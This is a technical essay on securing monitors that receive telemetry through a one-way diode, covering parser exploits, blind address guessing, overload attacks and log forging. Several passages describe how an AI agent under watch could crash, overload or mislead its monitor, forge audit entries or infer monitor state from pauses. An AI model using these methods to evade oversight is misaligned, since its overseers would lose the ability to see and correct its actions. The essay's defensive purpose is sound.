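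Without replies, Witty could not adapt to the version of the ISS module that each target ran. It relied on fixed memory addresses that were correct only for version 3.6.16, and it might only have crashed older versions. A protocol break would also have stopped Witty in its original form, because the receiving proxy creates new packets with its own port numbers. But it would not have protected a monitor that received recordings of network traffic as telemetry and ran the ICQ parser on them.

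### The Fluent Bit flaws of 2025

In November 2025, Oligo Security's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover* described five flaws in the log collector Fluent Bit. Oligo counts more than 15 billion deployments, and its list of users includes banks, AI labs and the major cloud providers. That figure is presumably a total of downloads over many years, so far fewer copies must be running at any one time, but Fluent Bit is still one of the most common log collectors.

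One of Fluent Bit's plugins gathers statistics about containers, the isolated packages in which many programs run. It copied each container's name into a 256-byte buffer on the stack without checking the name's length. Witty exploited the same basic error 21 years earlier.

The other four flaws concern tags and who may send them. Fluent Bit gives every record a tag, a label that determines which filters process the record and where it goes next. If the operator sets a folder but no file name for the file-writing plugin, the plugin uses the tag as the file name. It did not check the tag for dots and slashes. Oligo says this flaw had existed for more than eight years.

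To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to control the tag. Operators can tell Fluent Bit to take the tag from a field of the record, and an outsider might not know which one. But Fluent Bit compared field names only up to the length of the name in the incoming record, so if the operator had chosen the field "source", a field called "s" would also match. This length confusion corrupts no memory. Tags taken from record fields also skipped the usual cleaning, so they could contain newlines and control characters. If an operator set up user names and passwords but no shared key, Fluent Bit did not authenticate incoming connections at all.

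Each flaw depends on how the operator has configured Fluent Bit. The conditions below come from Oligo and from CERT/CC's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025):

| Flaw | Mistaken assumption | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12970 | A container's name fits in 256 bytes | Users of the Docker input, if the attacker can create or name containers |
| CVE-2025-12972 | A tag is safe to use as a file name | Users of the file output with no fixed file name, if the attacker can influence tags |
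| CVE-2025-12978 | A field name that matches as far as it goes is the right one | Users of the HTTP, Splunk or Elasticsearch inputs who take tags from a field |
| CVE-2025-12977 | Tags taken from a field contain no special characters | The same users |
| CVE-2025-12969 | Setting user names and passwords turns authentication on | Users of the forward input who have not set a shared key |

The Fluent Bit project describes the flaws as less serious than Oligo does. It had no reports of exploitation, and it describes the container flaw as exploitable only locally and the file-name flaw as a threat to files, without mentioning code execution (Fluent Bit, 2025). Oligo's claim that the file-name flaw can lead to code execution seems sound in principle, because the attacker also controls part of what the plugin writes. In practice, it depends on which folders Fluent Bit is allowed to write to, and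 Oligo advises operators to restrict them.

Advice about which versions were safe also conflicted. Oligo recommended 4.1.1 or 4.0.12. In a message to a security mailing list, *5 CVE's fixed in Fluent Bit*, Fischer (2025) reported from an initial analysis of the code changes that 4.0.12 fully fixed only four of the five flaws and that 4.1.1 was still partly vulnerable to the fifth. CERT/CC names 4.2.0 as the version that fixes all five. An operator who promptly followed Oligo's advice could have wrongly believed that the problem was solved.

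For a monitor behind a diode, the file-name flaw matters more than the overflow. The overflow is in the Docker plugin, which reads container names on the machine where it runs, so exploiting it would give the attacker control of a collector on the watched system's side. An AI agent with permission to start containers might use the overflow to alter telemetry before it crosses the link, but would not gain control of the monitor. The file-name flaw could give an attacker control of the monitor if another copy of Fluent Bit on the monitor's side accepted tags from across the link and wrote records to disk. Working authentication would not prevent this, because the watched system is a legitimate sender.

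### Packet analysers and intrusion detection in 2026

Analysts often examine recorded network traffic with Wireshark, which has a separate parser, called a dissector, for each of many protocols. Wireshark's *TLS dissector crash and possible code execution* (2026), an advisory of 29 April, describes a flaw in the dissector for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A malformed packet could crash versions 4.6.0 to 4.6.4 and possibly make them run the sender's code. Wireshark's developers knew of no exploit. They say an attacker could deliver the packet by putting it on a network that Wireshark is monitoring or by convincing somebody to open a file of recorded traffic that contains it. NCSC considers it reasonable to use a diode to send such files to an isolated monitoring environment. Analysts there open the files as part of their job, so an attacker would not need to convince them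 to do so.

Suricata's developers released fixes for 16 flaws in May 2026. OISF, the foundation that owns the project, rated four of them critical, a rating it reserves for cases where network traffic can trigger code execution in features that are on by default. Tenable's *Suricata < 7.0.16 / 8.x < 8.0.5 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) says only that the most serious of the four could crash the program. That flaw is a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data in memory as another. Type confusion can sometimes do more than crash a program, which may explain the critical rating.

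OISF attributes the unusual number of reports to analysis done by AI or with its help, and thanks the security firm Trail of Bits, which worked with Anthropic. OISF's next release fixed 14 more flaws, six rated high and none critical. It was the last release for Suricata 7, so monitors that still run that version will not get fixes for flaws found later.

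## Attacking without seeing the result

An attack sent through a diode has to be a blind exploit, which the attacker prepares in advance and sends without seeing its effect. The attacker can't see the connection close when the program crashes, collect memory addresses that the program leaks, or choose a second stage based on the results of the first, as they could on a two-way connection.

An attacker can make up for some of the missing feedback by testing the exploit privately on a copy of the monitor's software, but the copy has to match closely. When Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding unknown flaws, adapted its Pixel 9 attack to the Pixel 10, most of the work was updating offsets, the distances between items inside one software library, because the new phone had a different version of the library. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer (2025) studied real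 samples of an iPhone attack built by the spyware company NSO Group. Beer's early attempts to run them produced only crashes, apparently because the attack worked on a narrow range of software versions and Beer had no exact match. An attacker who sends an exploit for the wrong version through a diode does not learn that it crashed.

### Why attackers want feedback

Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the target doesn't know where its code will be in memory, because most operating systems now use address randomization, which loads a program's code and data at random positions. An attacker who overwrites a return address has to replace it with the address of some useful code. A wrong address usually points to memory that the program isn't allowed to use, so the program crashes. Address randomization would have caused trouble for the Witty worm, which used fixed addresses.

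*A Brief History of iMessage Exploitation* (Groß and Beer, 2022) describes the usual approach, which is to leak one valid address from the target, work out the others from it, and only then build the final attack. This requires a channel from the target back to the attacker, though it can be very narrow.

Groß (2020) measured how much a narrow return channel helps an attacker, using a flaw in Apple's iMessage. The iPhone's system libraries could be at any of about 200,000 positions, chosen each time the phone was switched on. Wrong guesses crashed the message-handling program, and the attacker had to leave about ten seconds between crashes to avoid longer restart delays. Trying every position would have taken three to four weeks. But iMessage automatically sent a delivery receipt after decoding each message, and no receipt came if the program crashed first. Groß could therefore test an address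 with each message, chosen so that either outcome ruled out about half the remaining positions. About 18 perfectly reliable results are enough to single out one position in 200,000, since $2^{18}$ is 262,144. The real attack took about five minutes. Jurczyk (2020) built a comparable test for Samsung phones, delivered by picture message.

Seeing the result can make a much bigger difference on servers. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues attacked servers by overwriting a stored address one byte at a time. If the server didn't crash, the byte was right. On a 64-bit Linux system with 28 bits of randomness, they needed 640 requests on average, compared with about 134 million for guessing the whole address at once. They called the attack "blind" because they had no copy of the program, but they could still see it crash. Through a diode, they could not have learned that the first byte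 was right.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A blind sender can still guess. Each record can contain the complete attack with a different guess at the address, and the sender does not need to know which record succeeded. Suppose there are $b$ bits of randomness, which means $2^b$ equally likely positions, and the program draws a new position at each restart. One guess fails with probability $1 - 2^{-b}$, so the chance that at least one of $N$ guesses succeeds is

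$$P = 1 - (1 - 2^{-b})^N$$

An even chance takes about $0.69 \times 2^b$ guesses. How long that is depends on how quickly the program restarts after a crash:

| Pace of guesses | 16 bits (about 45,000 guesses) | 28 bits (about 186 million guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 per second | 5 minutes | 2 weeks |
| One every 10 seconds | 5 days | 59 years |
| One every 20 minutes | 21 months | 7,000 years |

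The fastest pace is roughly that of a real experiment. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server that had 16 bits of randomness and ran up to 150 worker processes, replacing each one as soon as it crashed. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. The guesses in each trial totalled only about 6.4 megabytes of traffic on average, so limiting a one-way link's capacity would hardly hinder such an attack.

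Shacham and colleagues thought 64-bit machines would have at least 40 bits to guess, but Bittau and colleagues later counted 28 on 64-bit Linux and only 16 on the Mac. The table is only a rough guide to any particular flaw. Some flaws let an attacker change just the last part of an address already in memory, which leaves fewer bits to guess. Others work only if certain data happens to lie next to the buffer, so a blind attempt is less likely to succeed even with the right address.

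Choosing a new random position at every restart adds little protection against pure guessing. With $b$ bits of randomness, an attacker needs about $2^{b-1}$ guesses on average if the position stays fixed, because each failed guess can be crossed off, and $2^b$ if it changes. Shacham and colleagues conclude that re-randomizing is worth at most one extra bit. It helps far more against an attacker who can see crashes, because whatever one crash reveals is out of date by the next attempt. The byte-by-byte method therefore fails against servers that randomize everything again after a crash.

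### Restart limits and crash alarms

The monitor's owners can see parser crashes that the sender cannot. If they count crashes, they would easily notice thousands in a week, and the sender would have no way to tell whether they had already detected the attack.

Slowing the restarts gives the owners time. Groß (2021) found that Apple had started slowing restarts of the programs that handle iMessages. After a few crashes, the delay doubled each time, from ten seconds up to 20 minutes, the slowest pace in the table. But a delay without an alarm may only prolong the attack. Bittau and colleagues calculated that with a 30-second delay after each crash, the fastest version of their attack would still finish in about eight hours.

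A limit on the total number of crashes is stronger. If the parser stays off after ten crashes until a person has investigated, a blind attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 6,500 at 16 bits and 1 in 27 million at 28 bits. The limit has to apply to the total rather than the rate because, as Shacham and colleagues point out, if an alarm responds to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute indefinitely. At 16 bits, that gives the attacker an even chance of success in three and a half days.

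Shacham and colleagues were sceptical of crash alarms. They argued that an administrator could not diagnose an attack in 216 seconds, and that if a server shut itself down in response to crashes, anyone who could crash it could take it offline. The first objection is weaker for a monitor that restarts slowly, since five days is long enough for somebody to investigate. The second still applies, because a watched system that can crash the parser ten times can switch off its own monitoring.

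A flaw that has only caused crashes may still allow a more serious attack. The developers of the Apache web server believed for several days that a flaw in it could do no more than crash 32-bit systems, until somebody released a working exploit. Investigators are safer treating any crash caused by telemetry as a failed attack and keeping the record that caused it. Groß found that Apple's software sent the company's servers reports of which message had caused a crash, though the purpose of these reports was unclear.

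### FORCEDENTRY

An attacker does not need to guess addresses if the exploit can find them itself. In 2021 the research group Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an NSO exploit that somebody had used against a Saudi activist's iPhone. The activist did not have to open or click anything. Beer and Groß (2021) analysed the exploit for Project Zero.

The exploit arrived as a PDF with a name ending in .gif. It contained an image in JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing scanned pages. An integer overflow made the phone's software reserve too small a buffer for a list of the image's parts. The surplus data changed the recorded size of the page the software was drawing, so later drawing commands could read and change memory far outside the page.

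JBIG2 sharpens an image by combining groups of pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR. Engineers build computer circuits from the same operations. NSO's developers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer inside the image decoder, with registers and a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers. This computer searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic that an attacker's machine would otherwise have done. The drawing commands did not need absolute addresses at the start because they located memory by its distance from the page's buffer.

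FORCEDENTRY needed no replies. Groß and Beer contrast it with the 2019 iMessage attack, in which the attacker's computer had to work out memory addresses from delivery receipts. A diode would not have stopped FORCEDENTRY from taking control of the program that read the file, so hiding the result from the attacker is not a sufficient defence.

Beer and Groß rank the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had seen. It depended on a format that can hold tens of thousands of commands. A monitor that opens captured PDFs or images accepts such formats, while one that reads only log records with four short fields does not. Project Zero (2025) describes later attacks of the same general kind, which used "one-shot" malicious images to exploit a flaw in an image parser on Samsung phones. Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025.

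NSO's later exploit, BLASTPASS, which Apple patched in 2023, is evidence that feedback helps even attackers this skilled. Beer found that the files already contained correct memory addresses for the particular phone, so the attackers must have known them in advance. Beer's working theory is that they got the addresses through a separate exploit involving HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. With the addresses, they did not need to build another computer out of drawing commands. A diode would have blocked such a leak, so BLASTPASS in that form would probably have failed.

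BLASTPASS also had an encrypted second stage. Once running, the first stage read the phone's incoming messages until one arrived with the key. Those messages travelled in the same direction as the attack, so a diode would not have stopped them.

### Flaws that need no addresses

An attacker can exploit path traversal, as in the Fluent Bit file-name flaw, without knowing any memory addresses. Address randomization doesn't prevent this because it changes only where code is in memory, and the attack depends on how the program interprets a file name. Unsafe deserialization and malicious database queries don't require addresses either.

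The sender still needs to know something about the monitor, such as which folders the collector can write to. If the operators kept the default settings, the software's public documentation may be enough. Wrong guesses are also harder to notice than with memory corruption, because they tend to leave a stray file or an error message instead of a crash. A limit on crashes would not stop them, so the operators would have to look for unexpected file names and failed writes.

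Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw, could also be exploited without knowing any memory addresses, but the usual attack would have failed against an isolated monitor because it needed an outbound connection. Log4j interpreted certain expressions in the text it logged, and one kind told it to fetch a value from a server named in the expression. An attacker who could get such an expression into a log, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make Log4j contact the attacker's server. The server's reply then directed the program to download and run the attacker's code.

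In the Log4j attack, the harmful code was not in the log record, so the victim had to fetch it. A monitor connected only to an incoming telemetry diode cannot do so because it cannot send a request. This protection depends as much on the monitor's isolation as on the diode, so an office internet connection would remove it. A related Log4j flaw could still affect an isolated monitor, because in some configurations an expression that referred to itself could crash the program without outside help.

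### Feedback without a return path

A sender can get feedback even if the link has no return path. Apple's delivery receipts revealed crashes, though Apple did not design them to, because a crash changed something the sender could see. A monitor's visible behaviour can reveal crashes in the same way.

If a company pauses an AI agent whenever its monitor stops working, the agent or somebody controlling it can detect a crash from the pause. This is the same single bit of information that Groß got from each missing receipt. Other reactions can reveal more. If an analyst asks about a particular record, the sender learns that the record arrived intact and that a person read it. If the company withdraws a permission, the sender learns roughly what the monitor had concluded. The agent can also provoke a reaction by sending a record that normally leads to a pause. If no pause follows, the monitor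 may be down, or an earlier blind exploit may have worked.

Owners can make this feedback less informative, but they cannot remove it completely, because a monitor that never affected the watched system would be of little use for controlling it. A company could act on findings only at fixed times, so that an attacker could no longer link a pause to one record, but this would also delay an urgent shutdown. Apple separated the program that parses messages from the one that sends receipts, so a crash in the parser no longer stopped the receipt. Groß also noticed Apple's servers sending receipts for messages that the receiving device had not yet processed, possibly to confuse attackers.

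A crash limit also has to be stricter if the sender gets feedback. With 16 bits of randomness and a position that stays the same when the parser restarts, a sender who sees a pause after every crash could in the ideal case find the position with 16 well-chosen records. Only about half of those would crash the parser, so the sender would often finish before reaching a limit of ten crashes. With the same limit, a blind sender has a 1 in 6,500 chance of success. Drawing a new position after every crash prevents this search, because each crash makes the earlier answers useless. Apple's software now does this for system libraries after a suspicious crash. Other systems may not. Bittau and colleagues noted that the Windows and Mac versions they examined moved system libraries only when the whole computer restarted.

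## Inputs that overload a monitor

An attacker can sometimes make a monitor miss something by overloading it, without taking control of it. A resource exhaustion attack uses up something a program needs, such as processor time, memory or disk space. Unlike a monitor that has been taken over, an overloaded one still runs as intended, and any alarm it raises is genuine. But it can't process everything that arrives, and its owners may mistake the missing alarms for good behaviour.

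Prometheus, an open-source program that stores metrics, had a memory flaw until 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42154* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Prometheus reserved memory for a compressed request based on its declared length, without checking that length. A small request could make it reserve a huge amount of memory, and many at once could crash it. OSV's *GHSA-8rm2-7qqf-34qm* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates the effect on availability as high and on confidentiality and integrity as none. The flaw was in the part of Prometheus that answers requests for stored data, so telemetry from a diode would not normally reach it. But other products reuse the code, and DevGuard's *RHSA-2026:53412* lists the same flaw in a Red Hat update for an OpenTelemetry collector.

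Overloading a monitor is more useful to an attacker who controls only some of the telemetry, since one who controls all of it can leave out whatever it wants to hide. For example, an AI agent may write its own log while the operating system records which files the agent opens. The agent can't edit the operating system's records, but if both logs go through the same parser, it can keep the parser busy with its own log.

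### What a slow record costs

If the monitor's parser takes 4 microseconds to process an ordinary record, one processor can handle 250,000 records a second. At 123 bytes each, the length of the example record, they take up about a quarter of a gigabit link. If the sender finds a kind of record that takes 40 milliseconds to process, 25 of them a second are enough to keep the same processor fully busy. If these records are no longer than the ordinary ones, they need only about 25 kilobits per second.

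In practice the two kinds would arrive together. With $r$ ordinary records and $q$ slow ones per second, the share of the processor's time that they demand is

$$\rho = 0.000004\,r + 0.04\,q$$

The parser keeps up while $\rho$ is below 1. Above that, it loses roughly $1 - 1/\rho$ of incoming records. At 50,000 ordinary records a second, the parser is busy 20% of the time ($\rho = 0.2$). Adding 40 slow records a second raises $\rho$ to 1.8, so the monitor loses about 44% of its telemetry, although fewer than one record in a thousand is slow.

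Even one slow record can make a monitor lose others if the same program both receives and parses the packets. During the 40 milliseconds the slow record takes to parse, 2,000 ordinary records arrive, more than Linux's default 213-kilobyte buffer can hold, and a few hundred are lost. Adding processors increases the number of slow records an attacker must send only in proportion, so 250 a second can still overload a monitor with ten processors.

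### Early experiments on blinding detectors

Overload has been a problem for decades in programs that inspect network traffic for attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, listed processor time, memory, disk space and network bandwidth as resources an attacker could exhaust. They argued that a detector is easier to overload than the machines it protects, because it has to track what all of them are doing, while each machine handles only its own traffic.

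Ptacek and Newsham showed that a sender could mislead a detector about what its target had received, but they did not measure exhaustion. They wrote 27 tests and ran as many as they could against four products, including RealSecure, which the Witty worm infected six years later. Most of the tests sent a well-known web attack in some unusual arrangement of packets. None of the products recognized the attack when it arrived in fragments.

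*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) measured the effect of attacks on hash tables, which programs use for quick lookups, such as checking whether a source has appeared before. A hash function turns each name into a number that determines which of the table's buckets the name goes into. Normally each bucket holds only a few names. If an attacker chooses names that all go into the same bucket, the program has to compare each new name with all the earlier ones. For $n$ names, that takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about two billion for 65,536 names.

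Crosby and Wallach first tried this on the programming language Perl. In about an hour of computing, they found some 90,000 suitable strings. One version of Perl took 6,506 seconds to store them, while a version with a different hash function took under two seconds.

They then attacked Bro, an open-source detector now called Zeek. Bro's hash function was so simple that they could calculate 65,536 colliding packets directly. These packets cut its speed from 1,200 packets a second to 24. At 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, the attack made Bro miss 31% of its traffic, and a better ordering of the same packets raised this to 71%. Bro's hardware was slow even for 2003, and an ordinary flood of 400 kilobits per second would have used up its capacity. Faster computers have made those rates obsolete, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the number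 of colliding inputs.

The losses came in bursts. Bro fell behind until the operating system's buffer was full, lost almost everything while it worked through the backlog, then caught up, and the cycle repeated. If each record had an independent 44% chance of being lost, an attacker whose activity left five records would escape notice less than 2% of the time. During a burst, all five would probably be lost. A sender behind a diode can't see when a burst begins, but can try to prolong it.

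*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) describes an attack that overloaded Snort, an open-source intrusion detector. A Snort rule may look for several pieces of text in order, say A, B, C and D. Suppose a message contains 100 copies of A, then 100 of B, then 100 of C, but no D. Each time the search for D failed, Snort backtracked, meaning it went back and tried another combination of A, B and C. It would search for D a million times before giving up. Many programs that match regular expressions, which are patterns describing text, have the same weakness.

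About 8% of Snort's more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. The worst, a rule for email traffic, made Snort process attack packets 1.5 million times more slowly than average traffic. In a live test, Smith and colleagues sent 300 intrusion attempts over five minutes, among 10 megabits per second of ordinary traffic, and used backtracking packets to hide them:

| Backtracking packets | Bandwidth they used | Intrusions detected |
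|---|---|---|
| None | None | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 kilobits per second | 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 kilobits per second | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 kilobits per second | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 kilobits per second | 0 |
| One every 3 seconds, after the fix | 4.0 kilobits per second | 300 |

Smith and colleagues sent each intrusion one byte at a time, a second apart, which gave Snort many chances to miss part of it. A faster intrusion might have been harder to hide at the lower rates. Still, Snort showed few signs of trouble other than high processor use and occasional port scan warnings. MITRE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2006), the public record of the flaw, describes the result as "CPU consumption and detection outage".

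These attacks work without a reply from the monitor, because the sender can work out the input in advance from the program's source code and doesn't have to guess any memory addresses. Memory safety doesn't prevent them, just as it doesn't prevent path traversal.

### Records that grow after they arrive

Senders often compress telemetry, so an attacker can send a decompression bomb, a small piece of compressed data that expands to an enormous size. OpenTelemetry's *Security vulnerability in OTel Collector confighttp and configgrpc (CVE-2024-36129)* (2024) describes how one could crash the project's collector. For data arriving over HTTP, the collector checked the size of the compressed data but not the size after decompression. For gRPC, another common protocol, one compression method ignored the limits, and the vulnerable code ran before the collector had checked who was sending. A diode's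 proxies would not have stopped the bomb if they forwarded the data without decompressing it.

Nested data can also exhaust a parser's memory. JSON allows lists inside lists, and many parsers use more of the stack for each level, so a deep enough record can crash them. Formats such as XML let a document define abbreviations that contain other abbreviations. Ten levels of these, each referring ten times to the one below, expand to ten billion copies of the original text.

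Metrics databases commonly keep a separate series of measurements for every combination of labels, such as machine and event type. If the watched system sends a new machine name with each measurement, the database has to start a new series every time. Bro had a similar weakness, even without colliding packets. It used about 500 bytes of memory for each packet from a new random address, and Crosby and Wallach calculated that a server with 4 gigabytes would run out within two hours.

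Disks fill more slowly, but at 250,000 example records a second, the monitor has to store about 2.7 terabytes a day. When the disk is full, the monitor must either stop recording or delete old records. If it deletes the oldest first, the watched system can erase evidence by sending enough junk.

### Silent loss on a one-way link

On a two-way link, a busy receiver can slow the sender down, which is called back-pressure. In TCP, the receiver regularly reports how many more bytes it has room for, and the sender waits when there is no room. Back-pressure doesn't work across a diode, where the sending proxy may go on acknowledging records that the monitor is discarding. The watched system's software then gets no signal to slow down or resend anything.

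Ptacek and Newsham described a similar difficulty in detectors that monitor other machines' connections. If such a detector misses a packet, it can't request another copy, and it can't easily tell whether the packet is lost or just late. If it misses enough packets, it may lose track of the connection permanently.

Because a diode blocks replies, it prevents one kind of memory exhaustion, which affects the watched system rather than the monitor. OSV's *GHSA-w8rr-5gcm-pp58* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenTelemetry's exporters, the components that send telemetry. They read the collector's entire reply into memory without a size limit, so a hostile collector could exhaust the memory of the program sending to it.

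Sending every record twice, as pydiode does, helps with brief losses, but in a long overload both copies may be lost, and the second adds to the load. A slow link, or a monitor that can handle ordinary records at the link's full speed, would protect against a simple flood. But the attacks on Bro and Snort used 16 and 4 kilobits per second, which almost any useful telemetry link would carry.

A monitor can avoid losing records by saving them unparsed and analysing them later, at the risk of a long delay. Crosby and Wallach estimated that Bro would need 1.6 hours, instead of three minutes, to analyse an hour of their attack traffic at 16 kilobits per second. At 1.5 megabits per second, an hour of attack traffic would take a week to analyse.

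### Limiting the work

The most direct defence is to limit how long a record can be and how deeply it can be nested. For compressed data, the limit has to apply to the output during decompression. By default, OpenTelemetry's corrected collector allows 20 mebibytes for HTTP, both before and after decompression, and 4 mebibytes for gRPC. Lower limits can reduce processing time disproportionately. The worst Snort rules needed work proportional to the fourth power of the message length, so when Snort joined two attack packets into one message, the processing time rose almost sixteenfold.

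Size limits also reject some legitimate records. OpenTelemetry warned users that clients sending larger requests would start to get errors, and acknowledged that the collector had no good way to report the sizes of the requests it received, which would have helped users predict this. A client sending across a diode would not get the error. An attacker could also exploit the limit, for instance by giving a file such a long name that the operating system's accurate record of opening it is too big for the monitor to accept.

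Better algorithms avoid this trade-off. Smith and colleagues changed Snort to remember which searches had already failed at which positions, so it never repeated them. In the example with A, B, C and D, this cuts the searches for D from a million to about 100. The change increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1% without changing what the rules detected, and Snort's developers adopted it.

Some matchers read each byte only once, so their running time is proportional to the length of the input. But combining many rules in such a matcher can take an exponential amount of memory. If the program builds the matcher piece by piece to save memory, an attacker may be able to force it to build a new piece for every byte.

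For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts. For any two inputs chosen in advance, the chance of a collision is below a small known limit. In a test on data read from main memory, their version processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a very simple function like Bro's. A diode makes this defence a little stronger, because the sender receives no replies whose timing could reveal which function the program picked.

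*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* adds sorting routines to the list of common targets. Owners are unlikely to find every slow path in advance, so they can also set a time limit for each record. Smith and colleagues object that abandoning slow work causes lapses in detection, but an isolated lapse is better than a stalled parser, as long as the monitor keeps the abandoned record and raises an alarm.

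Quotas can stop one source from using up the other sources' share of the monitor's capacity. They should count processor time rather than records, because a source sending 25 slow-to-parse records a second would look unusually quiet by record count. They also can't rely on the source field to identify the sender, because the watched system fills it in. Separate links or separate credentials are safer, though credentials help only if the attacker can't steal those of other sources.

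### Noticing what is missing

If the sender numbers its records, a gap in the numbers shows that some were lost. The monitor can't request the missing records, but it can report to its owners how many were lost and when. A hostile sender can avoid leaving a gap by omitting a record before numbering it, and if the last records before a silence are lost, no gap appears until another record arrives.

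Heartbeats, which are short messages sent at fixed intervals, help a monitor detect silence, including when telemetry stops at its source. Vulners' *CVE-2026-45685* describes a flaw that could let malformed database messages crash an OpenTelemetry program that gathers telemetry by observing other programs. The crash would leave no gap in the sequence of records, because the program would have stopped producing them.

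A heartbeat should pass through every stage that ordinary records do. Otherwise it can give false reassurance, for example if the receiving proxy answers it while the parser is stuck. A better test is to occasionally send a harmless record that should raise an alarm, from a sender the watched system doesn't control. Snort was still running when it missed all 300 intrusions, so this test would have revealed the failure but a simple check that the program was alive would not.

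The monitor should also count the records that enter and leave each of its stages. Every record that arrives should end up stored, rejected, abandoned or still waiting, and any record not accounted for has been lost. These counts don't depend on the watched system sending truthful data. A separate small program should keep them, since an overloaded parser may be too far behind to report its own losses.

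### Fail-open and fail-closed

Owners who detect an overload still have to decide what happens to the watched system in the meantime. Ptacek and Newsham explain the choice with firewalls. A fail-open firewall lets all traffic through when it crashes, and a fail-closed one blocks everything. Similarly, the watched system keeps running when a fail-open monitor fails and stops when a fail-closed one does.

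If a monitor at the end of a data diode fails, the watched system keeps running unmonitored unless somebody has added a way to stop it. One option is a switch that pauses the system unless the monitor sends a signal every minute. The signal has to depend on the monitor having processed recent records, or an overloaded monitor may keep sending it automatically.

Failing closed stops an attacker from using an overload to let the watched system run unobserved. But it also lets anyone who can get slow records into the telemetry shut the system down. For example, if an AI agent logs the web pages it reads, someone could publish a page with text that stalls the monitor and so stops the agent. Ptacek and Newsham warned of a similar problem with detectors that automatically block the apparent source of an attack. An attacker could forge packets that seemed to come from an essential server, and the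 detector would block that server.

Whether to fail open or fail closed depends on which failure would do more harm. For a power station, where an intruder may want to cause a shutdown, failing open with an immediate alarm to staff is probably safer. For an AI agent that writes software, failing closed looks better, because a pause usually loses only some working time, while an hour without monitoring could do far more harm. Owners can make failing closed less disruptive by withdrawing only the agent's riskier permissions, such as internet access, until the monitor catches up.

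They may also want to tolerate short lapses, since staff will be tempted to switch off a monitor that stops work several times a day for no good reason. But if a rule allows a minute of lost telemetry before a pause, an attacker can repeatedly act unobserved for just under a minute. Like a limit on crashes, the rule therefore needs a cap on the total time lost.

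## Forged log entries and terminal escape sequences

A monitor that keeps up with its telemetry and has none of the flaws described so far can still mislead the person who reads its logs. An analyst also parses a log, working out where each entry ends, which program wrote it and whether it matters. The software that displays the log has its own rules for turning text into a picture. A hostile record can exploit the assumptions of either the analyst or the display software.

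### Log forging

Many programs still keep logs as plain text, with one entry per line. In that form, the example record might look like this:

`2026-11-03T14:07:22Z worker-07 file_read read 3 files from /data/reports`

Suppose the message contains a line break followed by more text. A program that copies the message into the log unchanged then writes two lines:

```
2026-11-03T14:07:22Z worker-07 file_read read 3 files from /data/reports
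2026-11-03T14:07:23Z worker-12 backup_done nightly backup finished
```

Worker-12 never reported a backup. The second line is the end of worker-07's message, but the file contains nothing that would let a person, or a program that starts a new entry at every line break, detect this. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, describes how this attack, called log forging, becomes possible when a program builds a log message from outside input without neutralizing characters that have a special meaning in the log. Inserting false entries is the mildest result it describes. Forged entries can also skew statistics or incriminate someone else, and unexpected characters can make the file unusable for the software that processes it.

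A forged record breaks the log format, so a monitor that handles the format correctly can prevent it. Format checks can't catch a record that is well formed but false, such as one that reports reading three files when the sender read three hundred. According to a summary that Alan Coopersmith of Oracle posted to a security mailing list, the Fluent Bit flaws of 2025 allowed both, since attackers could send false telemetry or put line breaks in tags.

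Forging log entries, like overloading, is most useful to an attacker who controls only part of the telemetry. The operating system may accurately record every file an AI agent opens, but the agent chooses the names of the files it creates, and a Linux file name can contain a line break. If the logging program copied such a name unchanged, the agent could add an entry to a log it has no permission to write to. Analysts would believe the entry because they trust the log. Linux's audit system guards against this by writing unusual names in hexadecimal.

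### Structured records

Writing the log as JSON prevents the simple forgery above. JSON does not allow a raw line break inside a string, so the serializer writes a backslash and the letter n instead. The extra text then stays inside worker-07's message field.

This works only if the program escapes every special character and nothing changes the text afterwards. CIRCL's *CWE-117*, a list of published flaws of this type kept by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, includes two that Apache disclosed in November 2026 in its logging library log4net. The library can write entries as XML, which uses angle brackets to mark where each part begins and ends, and it escaped any ordinary angle brackets in a message. But Unicode, the standard character set for the world's writing systems, also contains wide angle brackets for East Asian text. If the log file's encoding could not represent these, the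 library replaced them with ordinary brackets after the escaping was done, so a sender could forge complete entries.

The other log4net flaw involved a marker that ends a block of text in XML. A sender could put invisible characters around the marker so that log4net missed it. Programs that read the file could then treat later entries as part of the sender's message, which hid them. *CVE-2026-40021* (Karwasz, 2026) had already reported in April that log4net silently lost entries containing characters that XML forbids. An attacker could have kept an entry out of the log by getting one such character into it.

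Configuration can also undo the protection. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34478*, Log4j's developers renamed a setting without documenting the change, so line-break escaping stopped working for some users who had turned it on.

Valid JSON can be unsafe if another program reads it by different rules. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated checks on code, treats certain text in a job's log as commands. CIRCL lists a flaw in compose-lint, a program that checks configuration files and can print its findings as JSON. GitHub's software recognized commands even inside a JSON string, so someone proposing a code change could issue one by putting it in a configuration file.

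### Terminal escape sequences

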